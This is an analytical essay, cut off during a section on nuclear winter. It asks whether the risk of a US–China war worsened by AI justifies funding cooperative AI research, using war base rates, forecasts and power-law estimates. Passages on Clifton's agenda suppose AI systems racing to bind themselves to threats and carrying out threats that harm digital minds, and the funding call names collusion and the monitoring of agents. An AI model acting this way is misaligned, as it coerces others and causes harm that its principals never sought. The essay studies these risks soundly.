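# AI-triggered war between great powers as an extinction-risk case for funding cooperative AI research

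## The argument and the ideas it rests on

Cooperative AI is a field of technical research on how AI systems, and the people who use them, can reach and keep agreements that benefit all sides. Some of its early champions worried chiefly that powerful AI systems in conflict with one another might one day cause suffering on an astronomical scale. For people who care more about whether humanity survives, the field might matter because AI could help set off a war between great powers, meaning states with global interests and the military strength to defend them. The pair that causes most concern is the United States and China, both of which have nuclear weapons.

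Suppose a university team asks a charitable funder for $300,000 over two years to study how AI agents can make promises that other agents can check. The funder wants to reduce the risk of human extinction, and it cares about suffering but gives it no special weight against other goods. Is the risk of a US–China war a good enough reason to fund this project rather than pandemic prevention, nuclear diplomacy or work on making individual AI systems safe?

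### Extinction and astronomical suffering

Existential risk is the risk of human extinction, or of a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's long-term potential. A worldwide dictatorship that nobody could ever overthrow would be an existential catastrophe even if the population kept growing. Extinction risk is the narrower risk that no humans survive, for example after a large enough asteroid impact. The Global Priorities Institute's *Risks and Opportunities from Artificial Intelligence* makes a similar division for AI, with extinction as the paradigm case alongside the disempowerment of humanity and a dystopian world.

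An s-risk is a risk of suffering on an astronomical scale. The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Beginner's guide to reducing s-risks* uses factory farming as the nearest historical comparison. The meat industry has killed at least 10 billion land animals a year since 1970, and by 2020 it was killing about 70 billion a year. An s-risk would involve similar suffering on a far larger scale, for instance in a civilisation spanning many star systems that runs its economy on digital minds able to suffer.

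Extinction and astronomical suffering can each happen without the other. A pathogen that killed every human being would also end factory farming, and with nobody left to settle space or build digital minds, suffering from Earth would probably never reach a cosmic scale. On the other hand, a rich and peaceful humanity could settle other planets and take factory farming with it, causing far more suffering than there has been in all of history so far. Both could happen if AI systems wiped out humanity and went on to create astronomical suffering themselves. So a project that lowers one of these risks may do little for the other, and it could even raise it.

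How much this matters depends on one's ethics. Suffering-focused ethics is a family of moral views that give special weight to preventing suffering. Some of these views allow a large enough amount of good to outweigh a given amount of suffering. Others, including some forms of negative utilitarianism, hold that no amount of good can outweigh the worst kinds of suffering. Someone who holds such a view would turn down a billion new happy lives if creating them also meant one additional life of torment. Classical utilitarians weigh happiness and suffering on the same scale. If they expect the future to be good on the whole, they see extinction as an enormous loss because it would prevent all the happiness that would have followed.

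The Center on Long-Term Risk accepts that for people with views like the classical one, the choice between s-risks and extinction depends on empirical beliefs, and it grants that the worst s-risks seem much less likely than extinction. But it argues that most moral views agree that severe suffering is bad while disagreeing about what is good, so a person unsure of their ethics might favour s-risk work as the safer choice. Defenders of extinction work answer that if humans survive, they can think longer about ethics and act on what they find. The Center replies that this may no longer be possible once space settlement has scattered humanity or AI has taken control. This dispute could give our funder a reason unrelated to war to fund cooperative AI, but we have to leave it out of the calculation here to see how strong the case is on extinction risk alone.

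### What the research is about

*Open Problems in Cooperative AI* deliberately defines the field narrowly, as AI research that tries to help individuals, both humans and machines, improve their joint welfare. A simple example would be a protocol that lets two purchasing agents from different companies verify each other's commitments before they trade.

AI conflict research is the part of cooperative AI research that studies costly conflict, such as threats, failed bargaining and escalation (steps in a crisis that raise the level of force or threat). Clifton (2020) drew up its best-known programme for the Center on Long-Term Risk in *Cooperation, Conflict, and Transformative Artificial Intelligence*. "Transformative" AI means AI that changes the world at least as much as the agricultural or industrial revolution did. The programme covers what Clifton calls cooperation failures: destructive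 conflict, coercion, and social dilemmas that destroy value over long periods.

A social dilemma has an exact definition. Two players each choose to cooperate or to defect. Write R for what each gets if both cooperate and P for what each gets if both defect; if only one defects, the defector gets T and the cooperator gets S. The game is a social dilemma if

- R > P, so that mutual cooperation beats mutual defection;
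- R > S, so that mutual cooperation beats cooperating with a defector;
- 2R > T + S, so that the players do better by cooperating than by taking turns at exploiting each other;
- and either T > R (greed gives a reason to defect) or P > S (fear does).

An arms race is the standard example, and political scientists often model it as a Prisoner's Dilemma. In Clifton's payoffs for that game, each state gets −1 if both hold back and −2 if both arm. If only one arms, it gets 0 and its rival gets −3. Whatever its rival does, a state does one point better by arming, so both arm and get −2 when they could have had −1.

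The game of Chicken has a different structure. Two drivers head for each other, and the one who swerves loses face. In Clifton's version, each driver loses 10 in a crash, while a driver who holds course against one who swerves gains 1. Fear is now a reason to swerve, and a driver wins by being the first to make swerving impossible for himself and letting the other driver see it. Clifton worries that AI systems, or the people in charge of them, will race to bind themselves to threats because the first to do so gets the better bargain. If both bind themselves at once, they crash. He lists as an open question how much transparency between the two sides would prevent this. Monitoring might catch a dangerous commitment early, but transparency also makes such commitments more attractive, because a commitment can intimidate the other side only if they can see it.

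The argument does not require AI systems with goals of their own. Clifton says explicitly that catastrophic failures of cooperation can also happen among humans who use narrow but powerful AI tools. This matters for the funder's question because, for now at least, a war would be between the United States and China, whatever software their officials and generals rely on.

### Why the case has leaned on suffering

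The Center on Long-Term Risk describes its mission as reducing risks of astronomical suffering (s-risks) from powerful AI, and says the 2020 agenda still influences its priorities. In the agenda's introduction, Clifton states the aim neutrally, as preventing catastrophic cooperation failures. The Center was more specific about its motive when it presented the agenda to other AI safety researchers. It ranked s-risks from conflict among the most important, tractable and neglected, and suggested that strategic threats against altruistic values may be among the largest sources of expected suffering.

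The reasoning is roughly that a threat has to promise something its target wants to avoid, so if the target cares about the welfare of others, threatening to hurt others can be effective. An AI system with vast computing resources might be able to hurt enormous numbers of digital minds. Usually the target gives in or the threatener backs down. But if both have committed themselves too firmly, the threatener carries out the threat and causes suffering that neither side wanted for its own sake. This argument hardly depends on the chance of a war between the United States and China, though the Center did mention the Cold War as an example of how dangerous strategic threats have been to civilisation. The Center expected its agenda to be useful to people with many different moral views, but at least one outside reviewer thought it makes most sense under suffering-focused ethics.

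The Cooperative AI Foundation, a charity that funds research and the other main institution in the field, has a broader motive. It wants to improve the "cooperative intelligence" of advanced AI "for the benefit of all". The charity defines this intelligence as the skills needed to promote cooperation between humans, machines or organisations. In its strategy for 2024, the Cooperative AI Foundation (2024) counted war and climate change among the problems rooted in failures of cooperation. When it advertised for a new head in *Chief Executive Officer* (2026), it said it hoped advanced AI could help with climate change or geopolitical conflict, but feared that interactions between AI agents could cause serious harm. A profile of the charity on a jobs site, Idealist's *Cooperative AI Foundation*, adds nuclear war to the list.

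The Foundation already lists war as an example, and suffering does not appear in its statement of purpose. But persuading a funder who cares about extinction takes more than a list of examples. It requires estimates of how likely such a war is, how likely it is to cause human extinction, and what share of the risk cooperative AI research could remove.

The Foundation also sees a danger in its own field. An AI system that understands other agents well is better at both cooperating with them and deceiving them, and one that can commit to agreements can also commit to threats. The Foundation therefore tries to support "differential progress", meaning faster progress on skills that raise welfare in many settings than on skills that are equally useful for manipulation or coercion.

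### How much money is at stake

The sums are tiny by the standards of AI companies. The Foundation started in 2021 with a commitment of $15 million from a Swiss nonprofit now called Macroscopic Ventures, which said in a statement on the gift that its purpose was to improve the quality of life of future generations. The funder also promised $3 million in September 2021 to help establish a laboratory for the foundations of cooperative AI at Carnegie Mellon University, according to the EA Forum wiki entry *Polaris Ventures*, titled with one of the funder's earlier names. A later entry on the same wiki, *Macroscopic Ventures*, puts the funder's 2025 grants at around $30 million across all causes. It lists reducing "existential risks from conflict" as one of the funder's aims and cooperative AI as a means to it. This is close to the argument examined here, but the wording is a wiki editor's and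 the funder may describe its aims differently. The group of people and organizations involved is small. The same entry lists the Center on Long-Term Risk as a past grantee, and Clifton, who wrote the Center's agenda, is listed among the Foundation's trustees as a grantmaking officer at Macroscopic Ventures.

New money arrived in 2026 from outside that circle. On 11 June the Foundation announced a joint call for research proposals worth up to $10 million, as it set out in the Cooperative AI Foundation's *$10m Funding Call Launched with Schmidt Sciences, Google DeepMind, and ARIA*. Schmidt Sciences is a philanthropic organisation, ARIA is a British government agency for research funding, and Google's charitable arm supports the call as well. Applicants could ask for up to $300,000 in a lower tier, which is where the sum in the opening example comes from, or up to $1 million in a higher one.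 The partners invited work in four areas:

- realistic test environments for interacting agents;
- the science of how large networks of agents behave and fail;
- the protocols for identity, reputation and commitment on which agents depend;
- methods for monitoring and controlling agents after deployment.

As the announcement describes them, none of the four is about states or armed forces. The partners have in mind millions of agents from many different owners on shared digital infrastructure. The full call, the Cooperative AI Foundation's *Scaling AI Safety for a Multi-Agent World*, does list conflict among the ways groups of agents can fail, along with collusion and security weaknesses. A proposal on verifiable commitments between agents would fit the call well. The rules exclude lobbying and any research that focuses on advocating particular policies or laws, which would rule out a campaign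 for a treaty between Washington and Beijing.

Applications closed in early August, and the partners promised decisions for autumn 2026. In October the Foundation's list of posts included no announcement of awards, and its newest entry was from 9 September. So it is too early to say how much of the $10 million will go to projects related to war between states.

### The argument in five premises

The case for paying on grounds of survival needs all of the following to be true.

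1. A war between great powers is likely enough to matter.
2. Such a war could cause an existential catastrophe.
3. AI adds materially to the chance of such a war.
4. Technical research on cooperation can reduce what AI adds.
5. It does so at least as well per dollar as the alternatives.

The second premise covers two routes to existential catastrophe. A war might kill everyone, or do damage from which civilisation never recovers. It might also be an existential risk factor, meaning that it raises the chance of an existential catastrophe without being one itself. For example, a war that humanity survived could push the winners to deploy dangerous technology hastily. Some of these outcomes leave people alive, so a funder who cares only about extinction will want to know how much of the total risk is risk of extinction.

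The third and fourth premises together determine the leverage of the research, meaning the share of the war risk that a given line of work could remove if it succeeded and was used. If AI accounted for a fifth of the risk of war, and a successful technique could remove half of that fifth, the leverage would be a tenth. States might go to war over AI because they fail to reach a bargain that both would prefer, or because an automated system misfires in a crisis, and a given technique may help with only one of these.

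The first four premises multiply. In symbols, the reduction in existential risk is

w × c × a × r × q

where w is the chance of a great-power war over the period in question, c the chance that such a war leads to an existential catastrophe, a the share of the war risk that comes from AI, r the part of that share which the research would remove if it succeeded and was used, and q the chance that it does succeed and that governments or companies use it. Leverage is a × r. The formula assumes that a war with AI among its causes is as deadly as any other; if it is deadlier or milder, c has to change accordingly.

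If every factor were one in ten, a figure chosen only to show the arithmetic, the product would be one in 100,000. Doubling the chance of war would double the product. If nobody would ever use the results, q is zero and so is the product, no matter how likely or terrible the war. One weak premise therefore weakens the entire case, and strong evidence for the first two premises, which people find easiest to picture, cannot make up for a weak fourth.

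Unlike the first four premises, the fifth is a comparison between the reduction in risk per dollar from this research and from other uses of the money. The case can still be strong if the reduction is small, since the budgets are small too and a tiny cut in the risk of extinction may be worth a great deal. But the funder can spend its $300,000 only once, and even if the first four premises all hold, another project might buy more safety with it.

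## How likely a war between great powers is

The first factor in the calculation, w, is the chance of a great-power war. Published estimates range from a few percent to about one half, and much of that spread comes from people using similar names for different events.

The broadest event is any direct fighting between two great powers, which on some definitions would include a clash between warships that killed a hundred sailors. A war on the scale of the Second World War is far rarer. *Great power conflict*, a problem profile by the career-advice nonprofit 80,000 Hours, puts that war's death toll at about 66 million. A war between the United States and China is a separate event, because it might stay small, and a huge war could also break out between the United States and Russia while China stayed out.

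American and Chinese soldiers fought each other in Korea from 1950 to 1953, but that conflict did not become a world war. Our funder cares most about huge wars, because those are the ones that might threaten humanity's survival. But a huge war usually starts as a smaller one, so most estimates begin with the chance of any war and then account for how large it might grow.

### What the past suggests

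Great powers have fought each other about twice a century over the past 500 years, according to 80,000 Hours. That makes roughly a 2% chance in any one year. If the chance p is the same every year, and one year's luck doesn't affect the next, the chance of at least one war in n years is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

With p at 2%, the chance of a great-power war between the start of 2027 and the end of 2049 is 37%. By the end of 2100 it is 78%.

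The political scientist Bear Braumoeller argued in his book *Only the Dead* that the risk of war has not changed, even though the world has changed a lot in 500 years. He looked at pairs of countries that could plausibly fight each other, giving more weight to neighbours and to pairs that include a great power. For each year since 1800, he measured how often these pairs exchanged fire. He left out cases where only one side used force, since most of these are trivial. He then used a change-point analysis to identify years when the rate shifted by more than chance would explain. He found no steady decline. The Cold War had a higher rate of conflict than any other period since 1800 outside the two world wars. The rate fell around 2000, but only to about its level in the late nineteenth century.

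Braumoeller thinks wars come mainly from competition between international orders, which are groups of states with different rules and values, and that kind of competition continues today. The weakness of his data for our purpose is that nearly all the conflicts in them involve smaller states. Great-power wars are so rare that they could have stopped altogether in 1945 without changing the totals much.

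So the more direct evidence is the long peace itself. Stephen Clare, the researcher behind the 80,000 Hours profile, asked in 2022 how surprising it would be if nothing had changed. At 2% a year, the chance of getting through 77 years without a great-power war is 0.98⁷⁷, or 21%. (One can also run this backwards: the 77th root of 0.21 is 0.98, which gives back the 2%.)

The 77 years run from 1945 to 2022. Starting in 1945 is a choice that leaves out the Korean War, which is defensible if one doubts that China was a great power in 1950. At a constant risk of 2% a year, the chance of peace lasting the 81 years from 1945 to 2026 is 19%, and the chance of it lasting the 73 years since the end of the Korean War is 23%. None of these periods is long enough to rule out a constant risk. By the usual convention, which treats a result as surprising if it had less than a 5% chance, a peace that began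 in 1945 would have to last until 2094 before anyone could reject a constant 2% risk.

### Why peace may have become durable

The opposing view, defended most famously by the psychologist Steven Pinker, is that great-power war became much less likely after 1945 because the world changed. The possible causes are nuclear weapons, trade, international institutions and democracy, and some of these explain peace between great powers much better than others.

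Greg Cashman, who studies international relations, writes that most of his colleagues would agree that two nuclear-armed states are much less likely to go to war with each other. India and Pakistan still fought a small war in 1999, when both had nuclear weapons. Cashman also reports that nuclear weapons don't make military disputes short of war (usually defined as at least 1,000 battle deaths) less likely. If he is right, nuclear weapons leave the chance of some direct fighting high but lower the chance of a world war, because they mainly stop clashes from growing rather than prevent them.

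Bruce Russett and John Oneal estimated in 2003 that raising trade between two countries from a very low level to a very high one cuts the risk of a deadly dispute by 32%, and Clare cites 27% as their estimate of the reduction from the growth of US–China trade. If a 27% cut applied to all great-power wars, the yearly risk would fall from 2% to about 1.5%, and the chance of war by 2100 would fall from 78% to 66%. That reduction is far too small to explain the long peace, and trade was also at a record high just before the First World War.

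Democracies have almost never fought one another, and 80,000 Hours notes that the share of countries that are democratic has risen from under 10% in 1945 to about half. But this doesn't reduce the risk of war between the pairs of great powers that matter here, because each includes a country that isn't a democracy, the Soviet Union in the past and China or Russia today. Shared membership in international organisations seems to reduce the risk a little, but by Russett and Oneal's estimates less than trade or democracy does.

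Luck may also have helped keep the peace. On 27 October 1962, near the height of the Cuban Missile Crisis, an American spy plane on its way to the Arctic strayed into Soviet airspace because the northern lights hid the stars its pilot was steering by. Soviet fighters took off to intercept it, and American fighters carrying nuclear weapons took off in response. The pilot noticed his mistake in time. 80,000 Hours cites incidents like this as a reason to think the peace might easily have ended. They make a yearly risk close to zero hard to believe, though they don't prove that it was 2%.

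### How Clare got to 45%

Before considering the long peace, Clare gave the constant-risk view a 65% chance of being right and the durable-peace view 35%. He then asked how likely 77 years without a great-power war would be under each view, and shifted his confidence towards the one that made it more likely.

Constant risk gives such a peace a 21% chance. For durable peace, the results he published fit a yearly risk of about 0.4%, which gives it a 73% chance. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence, then puts his new confidence in constant risk at

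(0.65 × 0.21) / (0.65 × 0.21 + 0.35 × 0.73) ≈ 0.35

so the two views have swapped places. Over the next 77 years, constant risk predicts a war with a chance of 79%, and durable peace with a chance of 27%. Weighting each by his new confidence gives

0.35 × 0.79 + 0.65 × 0.27 ≈ 0.45

In 2022, Clare estimated a 45% chance of direct great-power conflict before 2100. The choice of starting weights has a limited effect on this estimate. Lowering the initial confidence that the risk is constant from 80% to 40% reduces the estimate from 55% to 35%. Clare thought this range was probably too narrow.

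The result depends heavily on the assumed yearly risk of 0.4%. Someone who firmly believes that peace will last might put the risk at 0.1%, and the record since 1945 could not rule that out.

To estimate the chance of very large wars, Clare combined the chance of a war with the historical distribution of war deaths. Most wars are small and a very few are enormous, and the distribution's tail is so heavy that the data are consistent with wars much larger than any so far. He put the chance of a war as bad as the Second World War or worse at around 10% this century. Given his 45% estimate for a great-power war, that implies that between a fifth and a quarter of such wars would grow that large. He was uneasy about treating escalation as random, as Braumoeller's model does, because who is fighting clearly matters. A border clash between China and India could become a larger war than one between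 Belize and Guatemala.

In 2023 Clare gave estimates for a shorter period, with a 30–40% chance of direct conflict between great powers before 2050 and a 10% chance of a war "we could reasonably call World War III". He said these figures did not reflect a major change of mind, but his 2022 model, run only to the end of 2049, gives about 21%. The difference comes from his judgement in the 80,000 Hours profile, where he weighs the historical record, forecasts, Cold War close calls and worsening relations between the great powers. He settles on about one in three and considers anything from 10% to 50% reasonable. That seems to me a fair reading of a bad decade, but it implies that the risk is concentrated in the next few decades and that the second half of the century will be calmer.

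### What forecasters expected in 2025 and 2026

Metaculus is a website that combines users' probability estimates for future events into one forecast. Its largest question on this subject, *Will there be a "World War Three" before 2050?*, stood at 22% on 6 September 2026, with about 3,300 forecasters. Astral Codex Ten's *Mantic Monday 4/18/22* (2022) recorded a rise from 20% to 22% in the weeks after Russia invaded Ukraine. The forecast was 31% in December 2024, as listed beside shibboleth's Metaculus question *If there is a WW3, what longitude will it start in?*, and 25% in June 2026.

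Mantic's *When will World War Three start* reproduces part of the forecasters' criteria, which require at least 10 million deaths in the conflict. That is less than a sixth of the toll of the Second World War, and this low threshold could by itself account for most of the gap between the forecasters' 22% and Clare's 10%. As an illustration, if the chance of a war exceeding a given death toll is inversely proportional to the square root of that toll, a 22% chance of a war with at least 10 million dead corresponds to about a 9% chance of one with at least 66 million.

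Of the forecasting questions on a war between the United States and China, *Will there be a US-China war before 2035?* (MetaculusOutlooks and TomL, 2021), on Metaculus, has the most forecasters. In mid-November 2025 it showed a combined forecast of 15% from 575 people, up from 9% from 433 people in December 2024. For smaller clashes, a list of related questions under *Will a new war or a substantial escalation to a previous war* (Metaculus, 2025) showed a 49% chance, as of October 2025, that US–China armed conflict will kill at least 100 people before 2050. *Will there be a US-Russia war before 2050?* (Metaculus-Partners and AlyssaStevens, 2021) had a forecast of 10%. The page for *China Russia war by 2035* (havlickova.blanka, 2021) showed 2% for that war and 12% for a war between China and India.

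These questions cover very different lengths of time, so it helps to turn each answer into the steady yearly risk that would produce it.

| Event | Period | Date of forecast | Forecasters | Chance | Yearly risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Third world war, at least 10 million dead | before 2050 | September 2026 | about 3,300 | 22% | 1.1% |
| US–China war | before 2035 | November 2025 | 575 | 15% | 1.8% |
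| US–China war | before 2050 | November 2025 | 60 | 15% | 0.7% |
| Active US–China warfare | before 2027 | November 2025 | 294 | 2.5% | 2.2% |
| At least 100 deaths in US–China conflict | before 2050 | October 2025 | 87 | 49% | 2.7% |
| US–Russia war | before 2050 | October 2025 | 406 | 10% | 0.4% |
| China–India war | by 2035 | autumn 2025 | 169 | 12% | 1.4% |

The figures in the second and third rows look inconsistent. A war before 2035 is also a war before 2050, so if both figures were right, the fifteen years between would add no risk. The inconsistency probably arises because different people answered the two questions, and only 60 answered the one about 2050. It would be unwise to treat either figure as accurate to within five points.

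The jump from 15% to 49% comes mostly from the death threshold. As a commenter on *War between the US and China*, a forum essay, explained, one sunken ship could cause a hundred deaths, whereas the essay's scenario for a limited war had 25,000 American and Chinese deaths and more than 200,000 Taiwanese ones. The sizes of wars vary so much that a lot of the probability lies between those two points. The commenter put the chance of a serious US–China war by 2050 at 10–20%. Forecasts vary widely even on the hundred-deaths question, Metaculus' *Will armed conflicts between the United States and the People's Republic*, where the middle half ran from 25% to 53% in January 2025.

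Clare's one in three is much closer to the forecasts than it first appears, because it covers every pair of great powers, while the 15% covers only the United States and China. If we treat the pairs as independent and ignore the mismatched dates, the forecasts for wars between the United States and China (15%), the United States and Russia (10%), and China and Russia (2%) combine to 25%. Adding China and India brings the total to 34%. The real total should be somewhat lower, since one war could draw in several of these countries at once.

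Surveys of experts give more alarming numbers, but these are easy to misread. In early 2025 the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, reported that 40% of respondents to its Global Foresight survey expected a world war within ten years (quoted in Improve the News' *Will There Be World War III?*). Since the 40% is a share of respondents, we can infer little from it about how likely they thought the war was. If 40% of them put the chance at 55% and the rest put it at 5%, the average would be 25%. The respondents also had no stake in being accurate, and they may have understood "world war" differently because they weren't given a death toll.

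Most observers expect a US–China war, if one happens, to start over Taiwan. Metaculus forecasters gave a 10% chance that China would attack or blockade the island during 2026, according to Improve the News' *Metaculus*. China had done neither by early December, though one year without an attack doesn't refute a 10% forecast. An attack on Taiwan also might not lead to war with the United States, because the US government would have to decide to fight, and a blockade might end without US and Chinese forces firing on each other.

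### Relations in late 2026

Nearly all of these forecasts predate the events of autumn 2026, some of which suggest a lower risk of war and others a higher one. President Trump and China's leader, Xi Jinping, met three times in 2026, in Beijing in May, in Washington from 22 to 24 September (Ha 2026, *China & Taiwan Update, September 25, 2026*) and in Shenzhen on 19 November. In Shenzhen they hugged, and Trump told Xi that with the two of them in charge "we are never going to have a problem" (Ng 2026, *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*). A fourth meeting should follow in December at the G20 summit of large economies in Miami.

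They have also kept their trade war on hold. Their October 2025 truce was due to expire on 10 November 2026, but US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent announced in September that it would last until 10 January 2027, according to *US, China extend trade truce to Jan 10* (2026). China in turn extended its suspension of a ban on selling the United States gallium, germanium and antimony, which are used in semiconductors and weapons, until 27 January. Voice of America's *China extends suspension period for its ban on export of critical minerals* (2026) reports both this extension and an American plan, announced a day later, for new tariffs, including 20% on Chinese goods.

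The dispute over chips got worse in the same weeks. The Trump administration began closing loopholes in its export controls after the head of the chipmaker Nvidia resigned in a scandal involving an alleged Chinese spy. Reuters' *As Trump basks in summit pomp, China's Xi strengthens his hand* (2026) reported that a rule further restricting China's access to advanced AI chips took effect on the day of the Shenzhen meeting. The next day Trump said he wanted China to get only "older chips" and wouldn't mind if it got none, according to MTPR's *Trump holds press conference after meeting with Xi and Putin* (2026). China's Commerce Ministry had already threatened countermeasures, The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row* reported. China hadn't taken any by 25 November, when The Straits Times' *China’s Xi plays long game on US chip retaliation after Nvidia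 saga* (2026) described Beijing as waiting to see how strictly Washington would enforce the new rules.

The signs over Taiwan are less friendly. At the Shenzhen meeting, Xi pressed Trump on the island and warned that relations could suffer. On 28 November Taiwan's ruling Democratic Progressive Party, which Beijing distrusts, won 10 of the 22 top local posts, up from five in 2022. Ha (2026) concluded in *China & Taiwan Update, December 1, 2026* that the party is now more likely to win the 2028 national elections. Taiwan's deputy foreign minister, Chen Ming-chi, had just named 2028 as the year to worry about, because China might act if it disliked the result. Earlier warnings had focused on 2027, the year by which American intelligence believes Xi told his forces to be able to invade. Il Giornale reported Chen's remarks in *Navi da guerra, pontoni d’assalto e lo spettro dell’invasione*, which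 also described a Taiwanese official's map from early November showing more than 100 Chinese naval and other government vessels across the region.

That month China also practised landing troops in a bay opposite Taiwan. Satellite images showed civilian ships linking up into a floating bridge about 800 metres long, according to Antena 3's *Imagini din satelit dezvăluie că China testează o nouă metodă de debarcare*. A security official told Reuters that the exercise was routine, though later in the year than usual, and rehearsed seizing small islands. The exercise is therefore evidence that China is improving its ability to invade, but weak evidence that it has decided to.

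The summits should probably lower w only slightly, because they depend so heavily on two men, and Trump has about two years left in office. The forecast for 2035 implies a 1.8% yearly risk of a US–China war, which adds up to about 14% over the eight years from 2027 to 2034. If good relations between the two leaders halved the risk for two of those years, the total would fall to about 12%. Forecasts that run to 2050 would change even less.

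### The part due to AI

None of these figures isolates the risk that AI adds, and that is the part our funder is trying to buy down. The historical estimates can't contain it, because they draw on centuries without AI. The forecasts do contain it, in whatever amount each forecaster had in mind, and "AGI/ASI coming soon" is on the Metaculus list of factors that make a third world war more likely. (AGI, artificial general intelligence, means roughly AI that can do most of the mental work people can do; ASI means AI far beyond that.)

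Multiplying w by a, AI's share of the war risk, makes sense if w is a forecast that already includes AI. If w comes from a historical rate, AI's contribution has to be added to it. For example, a funder who takes a rate of 2% a year from history would be wrong to attribute a fifth of it to AI, even if a fifth is a reasonable estimate of AI's share.

The Metaculus question *Five years after AGI, will there have been a World War III?* links the two subjects. Its forecast was 10% in October 2024, from 36 forecasters, and 8% a year later, from 60. The 8% may not include any added risk from AI. A steady risk of 1.1% a year comes to only about 5% over five years, but the question's wording seems to include wars that start before AGI as well. If AGI was three or more years away when people answered, the ordinary risk over the longer period is enough to produce the whole 8%.

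The Institute for Security and Technology, a think tank, came closer with *Forecasting the AI and Nuclear Landscape*, which it produced with Metaculus. It asked professional forecasters about escalation between the United States and China, and whether either country would build neural networks into the systems that control its nuclear weapons before 2028. Separate answers to those questions still wouldn't show how much AI changes the chance of war. For that, forecasters would have to estimate the chance twice, once with AI advancing as they expect and once in an otherwise similar world where it stalls.

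Clare's own figure shows how little current estimates depend on AI. His 2023 summary put the chance of a great-power war in roughly the next 30 years at about one in three, and didn't list AI among its reasons. The current 80,000 Hours profile adds that advanced AI could upset the balance of power and raise the risk, but the estimate is still about one in three.

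## Whether such a war could end humanity

The second factor in the funder's calculation, c, is the chance that a great-power war leads to an existential catastrophe, either because the war itself is the catastrophe or because it makes another one more likely.

No war has come close to killing everyone. The Second World War killed about 3% of the world's population, according to 80,000 Hours, and Genghis Khan's conquests killed about 9.5% over two decades. A war that killed all 8 billion people would be more than 100 times as deadly as the Second World War. To estimate the probability of such a war, researchers have either extrapolated the statistical pattern of past wars far beyond the deadliest of them or worked out what particular weapons could do.

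### Extrapolating from past wars

Most of the statistical work uses a dataset called Correlates of War, which counts soldiers' deaths in wars between states since 1816. In the version that 80,000 Hours used, the median war killed 8,000 soldiers, but the average was 334,000, because a few wars were enormous. Many researchers describe this pattern with a power law. If m is the smallest death toll that counts as a war, usually 1,000, the chance that a war kills at least x people is

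(m / x)ᵏ

where k is the tail exponent. With k at 0.5, one war in ten kills at least 100,000 people, one in a hundred kills at least 10 million, and so on upwards. A smaller k makes the tail heavier.

Braumoeller fitted a curve of this kind and found that any given war has at least a 3 in 10,000 chance of causing 8 billion military deaths, a figure that stands for everyone alive. Clare doubled the estimate to 6 in 10,000 because wars also kill civilians, so a war could end humanity with fewer military deaths.

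In Clare (2022), *How likely is World War III?*, he combined this with the rate at which wars begin, about one every two years, or 38.5 over 77 years. If the risk of war is constant, the chance of at least one extinction-level war in that time is

1 − (1 − 0.0006)³⁸·⁵ ≈ 2.3%

For the view that peace has become durable, Clare assumed 80% fewer wars and halved the chance that any one of them kills everyone, which brings the result down to 0.23%. Weighting constant risk at 35% and durable peace at 65%, as in his estimate for war, gives

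0.35 × 2.28% + 0.65 × 0.23% ≈ 0.95%

This is the source of his estimate of about a 1% chance of an extinction-level war by 2100. More than four fifths of that probability comes from the view he thought less likely.

The answer is very sensitive to k. Suppose there are 40 wars, the threshold is 1,000 deaths and the world has 8 billion people. The chance that at least one war kills everyone is then about 1.4% if k is 0.5, 0.3% if k is 0.6, and 0.06% if k is 0.7.

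Clare and Rani Martin later reviewed six papers and a book that had fitted power laws to war deaths. In the form used here, the exponents ranged from 0.35 to 0.74, with a mean of 0.60. The lowest gives a 14% chance of extinction over 40 wars, and the highest gives 0.03%. Power laws fitted to similar data therefore give estimates that differ by a factor of more than 400 when extrapolated to extinction.

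No single exponent fits the wars that have already happened. Half of them killed more than 8,000 soldiers, which fits a k of one third, and at that k one war in 200 would wipe out humanity. But the Second World War, the worst of the 95 wars with almost 17 million military deaths, fits a k of about 0.47. So the curve seems to get steeper as wars get bigger, and if it keeps steepening beyond the Second World War, the estimates above are too high. The evidence for this is thin because it rests on very few large wars. The dataset also lists only 23 states in 1816, nearly all of them European, so it misses most of the early wars elsewhere.

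Clare and Martin had their own doubts, partly because only two of the studies they reviewed had checked whether curves other than a power law fit. In both cases, other curves did. Some of these have much thinner tails, which would make an extinction-level war far less likely. They also considered an argument by the political scientists Claudio Cioffi-Revilla and Manus Midlarsky that enormous wars are rarer than a power law implies, because the public turns against a war as it draws in more people, and fronts and alliances eventually become too complicated to manage. Clare and Martin didn't find these explanations fully convincing. They concluded that nobody could rule out a war that killed everyone, which would be true whether the chance were 1% or one in a million.

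### A very different answer from the same data

Clare's 0.95% risk over 77 years works out at 0.0124% a year. In late 2023 a critic reran the calculation and put the chance of extinction through war at 6.4 × 10⁻¹⁴ a year, or about one in 16 trillion, which is about two billion times smaller. For each year from 1816 to 2014, the critic took soldiers' deaths as a share of the world's population and doubled them to allow for civilians. The critic then kept the worst tenth of the years, fitted 111 kinds of curve to them and took the median answer from the 100 that fitted best.

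With a power law, the critic's method gives 0.0122% a year, almost exactly Clare's figure. The two analyses therefore differ mainly in which curve they use. That choice matters so much because the worst tenth of the data covers only about 20 years, 12 of them from the two world wars. Curves that fit those years equally well give yearly extinction risks from zero to nearly 3%.

Taking the median is also questionable. Suppose 99 equally plausible curves give no risk at all and one gives a risk of 1 in 1,000. The median is zero, but someone who doesn't know which curve is right should expect a risk of 1 in 100,000, which is the mean. The mean is better in principle for a funder trying to reduce expected deaths, though one badly chosen curve can dominate it.

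The critic had a good argument against the curves that give high risks. For the yearly chance of extinction to be as high as Clare estimated, a war that killed a tenth of humanity in a year would need at least a 15% chance of going on to kill everyone. That seems too high for any war with existing weapons. Clare accepted that his estimate was probably too high, perhaps by a factor of ten.

But he was right not to accept the figure of one in 16 trillion. Most of the wars in the dataset predate nuclear weapons, and none was a full-scale war between two nuclear powers. Aaron Clauset, who has published some of the main statistical work on the sizes of wars, commented that such "calculations are fun, but they are not science." One reader of the critique pointed out that someone could apply the same method to past deaths from cars and factory machines and "show" that AI could never kill everyone.

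80,000 Hours has also moved away from the simple extrapolation. Braumoeller's curve gives a 1.5% chance of an extinction-level war this century if there are 50 wars, and 80,000 Hours considers this too high. World leaders would have every reason to stop before killing everyone, and the logistics of a conventional war that large are hard to imagine. If nine tenths of humanity were dead, few armies would be left to hunt down the rest. So an extinction-level war would probably need a weapon that keeps killing after the fighting stops.

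### What a nuclear war could do

Nuclear weapons might be able to end humanity by changing the climate. Burning cities would send up soot, and if it rose above the weather into the stratosphere, rain couldn't wash it out and it would stay there for years. The soot would block sunlight and cool the ground, and harvests would fail even in countries that had no part in the war.

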